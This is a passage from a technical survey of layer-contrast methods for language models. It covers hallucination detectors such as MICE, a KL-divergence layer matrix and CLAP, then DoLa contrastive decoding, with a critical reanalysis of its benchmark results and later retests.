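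For a 32-layer model, the features are 31 similarity scores and the raw confidence, which is the product of the call's token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It outputs the probability that the call is correct.

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, don't decode anything into tokens. Their input is the hidden state at every layer for a token that matters to the answer, such as the last one. They apply a softmax to the coordinates of each hidden state and compute the KL divergence for every ordered pair of layers:

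$$S_{ij} = \sum_k p_{i,k}\log\frac{p_{i,k}}{p_{j,k}},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the share of coordinate $k$ at layer $i$. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows when layer $i$ puts weight where layer $j$ has little. Each pair gets two values because the order matters: with base-2 logarithms, the divergence of (0.8, 0.2) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.28 bits, and the reverse is 0.32. A 32-layer model yields a matrix of 1,024 divergences. These go into boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and the output is again the probability of a correct answer.

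This matrix compares the coordinates of hidden states rather than tokens, so it does not measure layer agreement as defined earlier. Two layers can decode to the same answer and still have a large divergence. Belrose and colleagues found that a few dimensions take extreme values in some layers. A softmax exaggerates such values, so some of the divergences may reflect little more than those few dimensions.

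Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, let the classifier learn how to compare layers. Their detector, CLAP, takes the hidden states of all layers at the end of the response and uses a learned matrix to shrink each to 128 numbers. A transformer with one or two layers of its own attends over these shortened vectors as a sequence, like the words of a sentence. It outputs the probability that the response is a hallucination, meaning a fluent but wrong answer. CLAP can learn to contrast layers, but it could also rely on just one.

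### Compared with final-layer confidence

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on three Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The requests came from a synthetic dataset that covers 50 software interfaces (APIs), with 1,500 examples for training and 750 for testing. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

The raw confidence was badly calibrated, with a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.184 to 0.312 across the models. The random forest version of MICE reduced this to 0.032 to 0.041. But a simple histogram that replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy observed at that level in the training data reached 0.036 to 0.050 without using any intermediate layer. The differences between the trained methods were not statistically significant, so the improvement in calibration comes from training on labeled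 data.

A detector can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 70% of calls are correct, a detector that assigns 70% to every call has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish correct calls from wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues therefore also measure utility. A correct call scores 1, making no call scores 0, and a wrong call subtracts a penalty. With a penalty of 9, the system should make a call only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. The table gives the average utility over all such thresholds from 0 to 1. Every row uses the training labels.

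| Features and classifier | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, histogram | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Confidence, kernel regression | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Confidence, logistic regression | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layers and confidence, logistic regression | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Layers only, random forest | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Layers and confidence, random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

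The full random forest scores 0.024 to 0.040 above the best method that uses confidence alone, and it still scores higher on all three models without the confidence feature. This is the best evidence that comparing layers adds information beyond confidence. In a logistic regression, the layer scores add only 0.005 to 0.016, so most of their value seems to come from combinations that a weighted sum can't capture.

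It is less clear what the forest learns from the layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first half of the layers helped slightly more than the second half, although strings decoded from early layers look random. How closely a random string resembles a call may depend on the call's length or API. If so, the forest could partly be learning which APIs the model tends to get wrong.

CLAP's comparison with confidence is less fair, because the confidence score uses no labels. Suresh and colleagues used predictive entropy as the confidence score, which measures how uncertain the model was about the text it generated. They tested five models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-no questions require several steps of reasoning. The figures below are AUROCs for greedy answers, averaged over the datasets. Llama-3.1-8B has no Natural Questions result because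 over 95% of its answers there were wrong.

| Model | Predictive entropy | Linear probe, last layer | Non-linear probe, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.804 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.628 | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.697 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

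CLAP beats entropy by 0.08 to 0.10 on four models but trails it by 0.016 on the newest one. On StrategyQA, CLAP detected that model's errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500, while entropy reached 0.560. Where CLAP beats entropy, a linear probe on the last layer gets most of the same gain.

Badash and colleagues describe scores based on output confidence as easy to compute but brittle, and they did not test any. They compare their method mainly with probes, so their results can't show whether the KL matrix improves on the model's own final probability.

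### Compared with a probe on one layer

CLAP beats the linear last-layer probe, which has the same labels, by only 0.001 to 0.025. Adding sampled answers to the training data lets a detector learn to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. On sampled answers, CLAP beat a linear probe trained on the same data by 0.002 to 0.031. CLAP's attention mechanism doesn't seem to explain much of this lead. Suresh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on Llama-7B's hidden states after shrinking them and joining them end to end. With 128 numbers per layer, this classifier scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, while CLAP scored 0.820 and 0.866.

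The KL matrix does slightly worse than a probe when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Badash and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, with tasks that included trivia, film reviews, pronoun resolution and mathematics. The matrix's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the probe's on average. AUPRC is high when a detector can find most of the target cases with few false alarms. Reducing the hidden states to their relations with one another evidently discards some information about errors.

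A probe on the last layer may also be too weak a baseline. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On five question-answering datasets, the best layer was consistently an intermediate one, but its position varied with the model and the dataset.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the layer by the intrinsic dimension of its hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how they vary. They estimate this from the distances between each hidden state and its two nearest neighbours among the other examples. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is $2^{1/d}$, which is about 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for twenty. The dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and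 again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one surface wording. Their rule picks the layer at the earlier peak, skipping small bumps after which the dimension keeps climbing.

Probes on the layers chosen by the rule reached average AUROCs of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. Choosing the layer whose probe had the lowest loss on held-out data gave 0.725 and 0.846. The rule had a larger advantage on two summarization datasets, with 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral. The rule requires no labels, but training the probe does, and anyone who has labels can train a probe on every layer. In tests on Llama, training on every layer took about 30 seconds per dataset, compared with 10 for the rule.

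Detection can also depend on which token the detector reads. Every method that Wang and colleagues tested improved when it read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token. The improvement was much larger for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, and in one case it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A detector that reads the last token, as CLAP does, may therefore miss information that reading more layers can't recover.

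### On unfamiliar data

A detector trained on labelled data depends on that data. To test MICE on new tools, Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions, each without one API, and tested each version on the API left out of its training. For Llama-3-8B, the average utility of the random forest fell from 0.144 to 0.096, and that of the logistic regression from 0.125 to 0.114. Across the models, MICE was no longer distinguishable from recalibrated confidence. That comparison favours the confidence methods, which were trained on all 50 APIs. Even so, the forest's drop fits the suspicion that it partly learns which APIs tend to produce errors.

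When Badash and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the KL matrix's AUPRC was 1.0 to 2.9 points higher on average than a probe's. Comparing layers may capture something that different tasks share. But the two detectors also differ in other ways. The KL detector uses boosted trees instead of a linear classifier, and for Llama-3.1-8B it has 1,024 features, compared with the probe's 4,096. Testing a linear classifier on the matrix, or boosted trees on a compressed hidden state, would help separate these explanations.

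They report much larger gains, of 4.3 to 21.0 points, in a score based on the Brier loss, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). These gains are hard to trust. The score is one minus the loss, so always answering 50% would score 0.75. When both detectors were trained on Qwen3-14B and applied to a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits, all ten reported scores were below 0.75, averaging 0.370 for the matrix and 0.317 for the probe. Either both detectors gave probabilities worse than a constant 50%, or the figures are not on the stated scale. The AUPRC in the same test was 0.820 for the matrix and 0.800 for the probe.

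Suresh and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, for twenty pairings of five datasets. Depending on the model, CLAP's AUROC was between 1.6% lower and 3.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of a probe on the layer that had worked best on the training data. The absolute AUROC can be very low. On Llama-7B, a CLAP detector trained on TriviaQA fell from 0.820 on that dataset to 0.574 on questions about cities and countries, and one trained on Natural Questions fell from 0.866 to 0.558. Detectors with a similar number of parameters that took the layers joined end to end scored 0.568 and 0.544 on the new questions. These scores differ from CLAP's by less than the reported variation between training runs.

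### From detecting errors to changing answers

Intermediate layers worked best for Wang and colleagues, while the score from Liu and colleagues separated right from wrong answers most clearly at the last layer. The two methods read the hidden states differently, which may explain the different results. A trained probe can use any direction in the hidden state, including one that the model never turns into words. The score from Liu and colleagues needs no labels, but it depends on the unembedding vectors, which the model applies only after the last layer. It should therefore work best there, even if a middle layer contains more information about errors.

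Liu and colleagues also use their score to steer the model. At several of the upper layers, they move the hidden state a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, then let the model continue. This improved accuracy in all eight combinations of two small models and four reasoning datasets, by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points. The largest gain was 11 more correct answers out of 229 questions, and the smallest was one more out of 254. The method involves no training, but they tuned the step size for each dataset on validation questions.

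A detector can also be used to decide when to intervene. Suresh and colleagues generated a normal answer first and replaced it with one from DoLa only if CLAP flagged it as wrong. Across three models and two datasets, the average share of right answers was 42.1% with normal decoding, 49.1% with DoLa on every question, and 53.8% with DoLa on flagged questions only. But normal decoding did best for Llama-7B on TriviaQA, with 57.3% of answers right, compared with 48.6% for DoLa on every question and 56.3% for DoLa on flagged questions only.

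## DoLa: choosing tokens by contrasting layers

DoLa uses differences between layers to change the next token, not to grade a finished answer as a detector does. LLaMA-7B's predictions of names and dates change in its upper layers, and Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa to amplify what those changes add.

### What changes late

In their example, LLaMA-7B answers a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, Wole Soyinka, who won it in 1986. For each token of the answer, Chuang and colleagues measured how far the readout at every second layer was from the readout at the last one, layer 32. The values, which go up to 23.84, appear in Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), which includes the DoLa work. At layer 24, "was" had a value of 0.8 and "first" 0.02, while the four digits of "1986" were all above 18. Function words don't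 always stay close to the final readout, though. At layer 30, the value for "was" had risen to 6.45, higher than for any other token except the final "6".

They also tested 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset with labelled names, and recorded which layer's readout differed most from the last layer's. It was one of layers 20 to 30 for 59% of tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. For 76% of the other tokens, it was layer 0, the embedding. The test fed the model existing sentences, so the model may sometimes have predicted an ordinary word where a name came next.

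These measurements show when predictions change, but not whether the changes are correct. On a poster about the method, Chuang and colleagues call it a hypothesis that contrasting the layers before and after a sharp change makes a model more factual.

### Contrastive decoding

DoLa takes its scoring rule from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which compares two separate models, a strong "expert" and a weak "amateur". In the example from *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), the expert is the largest GPT-2 and the amateur is the smallest. Each candidate token gets the score

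$$\log p_{\mathrm{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{amateur}}(x).$$

A token scores high only if the expert gives it a much higher probability than the amateur does. Subtracting the amateur's scores is meant to remove some faults, such as repetition, that are stronger in the amateur than in the expert. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2025) extends the method to several amateurs, each of which can represent a different fault.

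The ratio is unreliable for improbable tokens. If the expert gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the amateur gives it one in a billion, the token's ratio is 1,000, far above that of any sensible word. Contrastive decoding therefore scores only tokens that pass a plausibility threshold:

$$p_{\mathrm{expert}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\mathrm{expert}}(w).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a token must have at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top choice.

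The threshold also keeps the contrast from overriding an obvious choice. Suppose the amateur gives the obvious next word a probability of 0.99 and the expert gives it 0.98. The word's ratio of expert to amateur probability is slightly below 1, so a rival whose probability rises from amateur to expert would otherwise score higher. But the expert can give no rival more than 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.098, so the obvious word is the only candidate left.

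### The algorithm

DoLa replaces the amateur with an earlier layer of the same model. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. Apply the model's output step to the hidden states of a set of candidate layers. These are the even-numbered layers in one part of the network, such as layers 0 to 14 or 16 to 30 of LLaMA-7B.
2. Compute the JSD between each candidate's distribution and the last layer's, and select the layer with the largest value.
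3. Remove every token whose last-layer probability is below 0.1 of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token by the log of its last-layer probability divided by its probability at the selected layer, then apply a softmax.
5. Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a repetition penalty of 1.2, and choose the next token.

If $q_N$ is the distribution at the last layer and $q_M$ the one at the selected layer, the result before the repetition penalty is

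$$\hat p(x) \propto \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

for tokens that pass the threshold, and zero for all others. The selected layer can change from one token to the next.

DoLa needs the penalty because it tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long reasoning. It's hard to tell how much the penalty contributes to the results. According to the 2023 paper, the penalty improves DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K, but Chuang says in the thesis that DoLa gets worse as the penalty grows. Both could be true if a small penalty helps and a larger one hurts.

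DoLa adds little computation because an ordinary pass through the model already computes the hidden states. It applies the output step eight to ten more times per token, whereas contrastive decoding has to run a second model. Chuang and colleagues found that decoding took 1.01 to 1.08 times as long as normal. LLaMA-7B, for example, went from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds per token.

The DoLa code on Hugging Face differs from the published description in two ways. It reads the early layers without the normalisation that normally precedes the output step, so these are not quite logit-lens readouts. It also reverses the KL divergences inside the JSD, measuring from the average distribution to each layer instead of from each layer to the average. Unlike the true JSD, which never exceeds 1 bit, the reversed version has no upper limit, and it grows large when one layer gives substantial probability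 to tokens to which the other gives almost none.

The original experiments probably used the reversed version too. The code averages over the vocabulary instead of summing. If the published values were also averaged, the maximum of 23.84, which the thesis gives in units of $10^{-5}$, corresponds to about 11 bits for LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary. The reversal can change which layer DoLa selects, so an implementation that follows the formula in the paper may not reproduce the paper's results exactly.

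### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. A model is completing the sentence "The capital of Washington State is", and DoLa has selected an earlier layer to contrast with the final layer.

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio | Passes the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | Yes |
| Stray token | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | No |

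Greedy decoding would pick "Seattle". The threshold is a tenth of the last-layer probability of "Seattle", or 0.035. This removes the stray token, which would otherwise have by far the highest ratio. If no other token passes, the softmax turns the ratios of 6 for "Olympia" and 0.875 for "Seattle" into probabilities of 87% and 13%.

The threshold also limits what DoLa can correct, because the right answer must already have at least a tenth of the probability of the model's top choice. If the last layer gave "Olympia" a probability of 0.03, DoLa would exclude it no matter how high its ratio was.

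### Results on LLaMA

Chuang and colleagues tested the four LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that are likely to elicit common misconceptions. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each written answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the table gives the combined score. In FACTOR, the model is given a long passage and four possible continuations, one of them factually correct. FACTOR has one set based on news and one based on Wikipedia. In contrastive decoding, LLaMA-7B served as the amateur for the three larger models. All figures are percentages.

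| Model | Method | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Normal | 26.9 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 10.8 |
| 7B | DoLa | 40.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 10.5 |
| 13B | Normal | 32.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 16.7 |
| 13B | Contrastive decoding | 44.4 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
| 13B | DoLa | 44.6 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 18.0 |
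| 33B | Normal | 31.7 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 33.8 |
| 33B | Contrastive decoding | 36.7 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 28.4 |
| 33B | DoLa | 49.1 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 35.5 |
| 65B | Normal | 34.8 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 51.2 |
| 65B | Contrastive decoding | 43.4 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 70.5 | 44.0 |
| 65B | DoLa | 49.2 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 54.0 |

The gains on written TruthfulQA answers, 12 to 17 points, are much larger than those on the other benchmarks. Scores rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR and by 1.0 to 4.0 on StrategyQA. GSM8K scores fell slightly at 7B and rose at the larger sizes. The paper's appendix gives more precise GSM8K figures, including 53.6% instead of 54.0% for DoLa at 65B. By these figures, DoLa solved 4 fewer of the 1,319 test problems at 7B, and 18, 21 and 32 more at 13B, 33B and 65B. These changes are modest, and the paper gives no error bars.

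On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the 33B model's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by making it answer more questions. The model can reply "I have no comment", which the judges count as truthful but uninformative. It gave this reply to 38.1% of questions with normal decoding and 8.2% with DoLa. Its score for truthfulness alone fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment with normal decoding, but with DoLa it said that the shoes make it harder to hide, which the judges rated untruthful.

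Fewer refusals don't explain the whole gain, though. If we assume that the judges counted every refusal as truthful and exclude them, DoLa raises the truthful share of the remaining answers from 28% to 42% at 7B and from 38% to 52% at 65B. The gain is 13 to 14 points at all four sizes. In one example, DoLa changed the model's answer for when the Declaration of Independence was signed from July 4 to August 2, 1776. The gain among non-refusals is the best evidence in the paper that DoLa makes answers more truthful, although it relies on automated judges and a single benchmark.

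### Comparisons with other methods

Inference-time intervention trains a linear classifier on labelled TruthfulQA answers and uses it to shift the model's activations. On LLaMA-7B, the only size at which the two methods were compared, it scored 43.5% on the combined measure, 2.7 points above DoLa. DoLa doesn't train a classifier, but it also uses labelled questions to choose its range of candidate layers.

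Contrastive decoding refused far more often than DoLa, on 62.7% of the TruthfulQA questions at 33B. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model is better at following the prompt, which mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply, so the contrast with the 7B model favours that reply. With refusals left out as before, contrastive decoding was about as truthful as DoLa, with rates of 44%, 50% and 55% at the three sizes, compared with 48%, 53% and 52% for DoLa. But it answered fewer questions, which may have been the easier ones.

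On GSM8K, contrastive decoding lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 7.6 points. The 7B amateur has some reasoning ability, so subtracting its predictions may remove good reasoning along with errors. Chuang and colleagues therefore tried six smaller or different amateurs. Only one combination beat normal decoding. With a 1.3B amateur, the 33B model scored 34.9%, compared with 33.8% for normal decoding and 35.4% for DoLa. For mathematics, an early layer seems to be a safer contrast than any of these amateurs.

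Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare longer answers to 80 general questions. Across the four model sizes, DoLa won on 39 to 52 questions and lost on 25 to 38. At least one of GPT-4's published verdicts is wrong. With DoLa, the 33B model estimated that a grain of salt contains about $7 \times 10^{25}$ atoms, almost 200,000 times too many for the mass it had assumed. GPT-4 gave this answer 8 out of 10 and praised its accuracy. The comparison may reward detailed answers more than correct ones.

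DoLa also worked on MPT-7B, an open model from another developer, raising its combined TruthfulQA score from 26.6% to 46.0%. It failed on the 335-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, where accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR News and from 31.6% to 20.9% on FACTOR Wiki, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully, which would explain why DoLa doesn't help but not why it lowers accuracy below chance.

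### Which layers to contrast

DoLa selects a layer automatically, but only within a range that the user has to choose. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation questions to find the best one. The highest range worked best for TruthfulQA, and the lowest for FACTOR and GSM8K. They reused the range chosen for GSM8K on StrategyQA and in the GPT-4 comparison. For TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they used one half of the benchmark to choose the range for the other half. Choosing among so few options carries little risk of overfitting, but a user with a new task and no labelled examples would have to guess.

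Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to answer length. TruthfulQA answers are short and depend on a few factual tokens, so a high layer is useful as a contrast. FACTOR continuations are whole sentences, and most of their tokens carry no facts and are already settled in the upper layers.

The Soyinka example suggests that DoLa works quite differently in the two ranges. Within the high range of LLaMA-7B, the largest divergence falls at layers 20 to 24 for the first three tokens of the name and the four digits of the year, and at layer 16 for the other 17 tokens. This is the behaviour the method was designed for. Within the low range, the largest divergence falls at layer 0 for all 24 tokens, with one tie. Layer 0 contains only the embedding of the latest token, with no information from the rest of the text. If other texts behave the same way, DoLa on FACTOR and GSM8K mostly compares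 the last layer with a readout based only on the latest token. The contrast then covers everything the network computes and does not single out late revisions.

A fixed layer, chosen with validation questions, often works as well as the automatic choice. The fixed layer did better in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR, by up to 1.3 points, while DoLa did better in seven of eight on StrategyQA and GSM8K. But the best fixed layer can depend heavily on the sample of questions. For LLaMA-7B, it was layer 10 on one random tenth of the GSM8K training set and layer 2 on another. The main benefit of selecting by JSD is avoiding the search for a fixed layer.

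As a control, Chuang and colleagues chose the layer at random on FACTOR. This scored 1.5 to 7.8 points lower than using no contrast at 13B, 33B and 65B. At 7B it scored higher than no contrast, by 1.7 points on News and 1.0 on Wiki, but still lower than DoLa. The choice of layer therefore matters in the larger models, but the control doesn't show that JSD is the right way to choose it. Changing the layer at random from token to token adds noise to each continuation's total score, which a fixed layer doesn't.

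### The multiple-choice scores

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model scores a list of true and false answers instead of writing its own. Each answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. MC1 checks whether the answer marked as best outscores every false one. MC2 converts the scores into probabilities and measures the share that goes to true answers. MC3 is the share of true answers that outscore every false one. The column for layer 0 shows the results of always contrasting with the embedding.

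| Model | MC1, normal | MC1, DoLa | MC2, normal | MC2, layer 0 | MC2, DoLa | MC3, normal | MC3, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 19.2 | 32.1 |
| 13B | 28.3 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| 33B | 31.7 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 34.0 |
| 65B | 30.8 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 22.7 | 34.3 |

MC2 rises by 13 to 23 points, while MC1 hardly changes at the three larger sizes. Part of the MC2 gain probably comes from how DoLa computes scores. In ordinary generation, DoLa never selects a token below the plausibility threshold. Here the answers are fixed in advance and may contain such tokens, so Chuang and colleagues give each of them a score of −1000. When the scores are converted to probabilities, an answer with one such token gets almost no probability if another answer has none, regardless of its other tokens.

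This can raise MC2 even when the ranking of the answers stays the same. In an invented example with three questions, each with one true and one false answer, the model gives the true answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so MC2 is 43%. If the lower-ranked answer to each question contains one masked token, those probabilities become 1, 1 and 0, and MC2 rises to 67%. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the same masking would lower MC2 from 57% to 33%.

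No experiment in the paper isolates the −1000 rule, but two others suggest that MC2 depends heavily on how answers are scored. Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax for this test alone because the results were better without it. Restoring it on LLaMA-7B lowers MC2 from 63.8 to 52.2, which removes half of the gain over normal decoding, but lowers MC1 by only 0.3 points. Without the softmax, token scores can be positive, so a longer answer can score higher just by having more tokens. For example, if the embedding readout gave all of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens equal probability, each unmasked token would add about 10.4 to an answer's usual log-probability.

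Contrasting the final layer with layer 0, the embedding alone, gives 88% to 94% of DoLa's MC2 gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on isolating what the upper layers add.

Scoring probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. MC3 depends only on how the answers are ranked, and it rises by 10 to 14 points, though the −1000 rule can also change rankings by pushing down any answer with a masked token. On GPT-2 Medium, MC2 fell from 41.9 to 41.4, so the scoring doesn't automatically raise MC2. A direct test would apply the −1000 rule to normal decoding. Until someone runs that test, MC2 is poor evidence for DoLa, and the written answers are more informative.

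Separately, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that the old multiple-choice format could inflate scores and offers a corrected version. Results on the two versions were very similar, so this flaw probably didn't affect earlier scores much.

### Why a late change is not a check

DoLa scores each token that passes the threshold by the ratio of its last-layer probability to its earlier-layer probability. Normal decoding uses the last-layer probability itself, which is the earlier-layer probability multiplied by this ratio. DoLa therefore ignores how probable the token already was at the earlier layer, and its formula doesn't compare tokens with facts.

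This helps when the earlier layer favours a plausible mistake and the later layers correct it, but it does harm when the earlier layer was right. In another invented example, the prompt asks for the largest city in Washington State, which is Seattle. An earlier layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 and "Olympia" 0.03, and the last layer gives them 0.55 and 0.12. "Seattle" is still much more likely, but the ratio is 4 for "Olympia" and 0.92 for "Seattle", and both pass the threshold of 0.055. DoLa would therefore choose "Olympia", with a probability of 81% if no other token passes.

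The method therefore assumes that late layers improve the prediction more often than not, at least where two or more tokens are plausible. This assumption may hold for many factual questions, but it failed in experiments by Halawi and colleagues, where the late layers of GPT-J copied false labels from the prompt.

DoLa also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model learned a falsehood in training, the later layers may add it, and the contrast will then amplify it. In the thesis, Chuang calls DoLa ill-suited to errors about a supplied document, such as a summary that reports rising revenue when the article says it fell. The model gets this information from the prompt through attention, so there is no reason to expect an earlier layer to hold a less accurate version that DoLa could subtract.

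## Layer contrast on later models

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa gained 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA with LLaMA, a family of models from early 2023. Other researchers have since found mostly smaller gains, or none, on open models released up to 2024. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a likely reason in the distribution that DoLa divides by.

### Dividing by a flat distribution

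Yu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The average entropy was 1.37 for the model's normal output distribution and 11.75 for the distribution read out from the earlier layer that DoLa selects.

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens is $\ln V$, which is 11.76 for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1. Yu and colleagues don't state their unit, but natural logarithms fit their worked example, where the early layer gives tokens a probability of about $10^{-5}$, close to 1/128,256. The early readout is therefore almost uniform. If $q_M(x)$ is $1/V$ for every token, DoLa's formula becomes

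$$\hat p(x) \propto \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} = V\,q_N(x) \propto q_N(x).$$

The factor $V$ is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax, so greedy decoding picks the same token with or without DoLa unless the repetition penalty changes the choice. A real readout is never exactly uniform, but in the worked example the 25 highest logits at the early layer were all below 0.3. A token with a logit of 0.3 is only 1.35 times as probable as one with a logit of 0, so a contrast this weak mostly reorders tokens that were nearly tied.

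The selection rule makes this worse, because when the last layer is confident, the readout with the largest JSD from it is usually the flattest. On TruthfulQA, DoLa consistently chose layer 16 when it could choose from layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when it could choose from layers 0 to 15. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) found that DoLa also chose layer 16 for over 80% of TruthfulQA tokens on the original LLaMA-7B. DoLa can evidently help even when it nearly always uses the same layer, provided that layer's readout contains something worth subtracting.

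Some of the flatness may come from the software. Yu and colleagues used the Hugging Face version of DoLa for their generation tests, and this version skips the normalisation before the output step. Hidden states tend to be shorter in early layers, so without normalisation they produce smaller logits. Normalisation would probably sharpen the early readout. But rescaling alone would not change which tokens rank highest, and on average only 0.43 of the early readout's 25 most probable tokens were among the final layer's top 25.

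### Retests across model families

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers and then six plausibility thresholds, including no threshold. They also restored the final softmax that Chuang and colleagues had left out of the multiple-choice scoring. The table gives percentages for normal decoding and for DoLa at its best setting, chosen by MC1 score for TruthfulQA and by accuracy for FACTOR.

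| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
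| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA and Pythia improve clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia gets worse on FACTOR. The scores of Llama-3-8B, Mistral and OLMo don't change at the reported precision. A uniform divisor would leave them unchanged if the search had also switched off the threshold.

Da Silva and colleagues give a related explanation. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the layers and found that both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. DoLa relies instead on the pattern in the Washington example, where "Seattle" is already probable at an early layer and "Olympia" gains probability later. If both answers are still improbable at the early layer, that layer can't help to choose between them.

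It's still unclear why LLaMA and Pythia respond differently from the rest. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the cause was the second stage of training that many recent models go through, but OLMo already showed the late jump after 100 billion tokens, early in its first stage. They also compared the models' architectures and found no feature that matched the results.

### Removing layers instead of stopping early

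If an early readout is too crude to contrast with, an alternative is to weaken the whole model and use its prediction instead. PruneCD does this by skipping a few layers but keeping the last ones, so the weaker prediction still goes through the usual final processing. On the same TriviaQA questions, the pruned model's entropy was 2.27, and it shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

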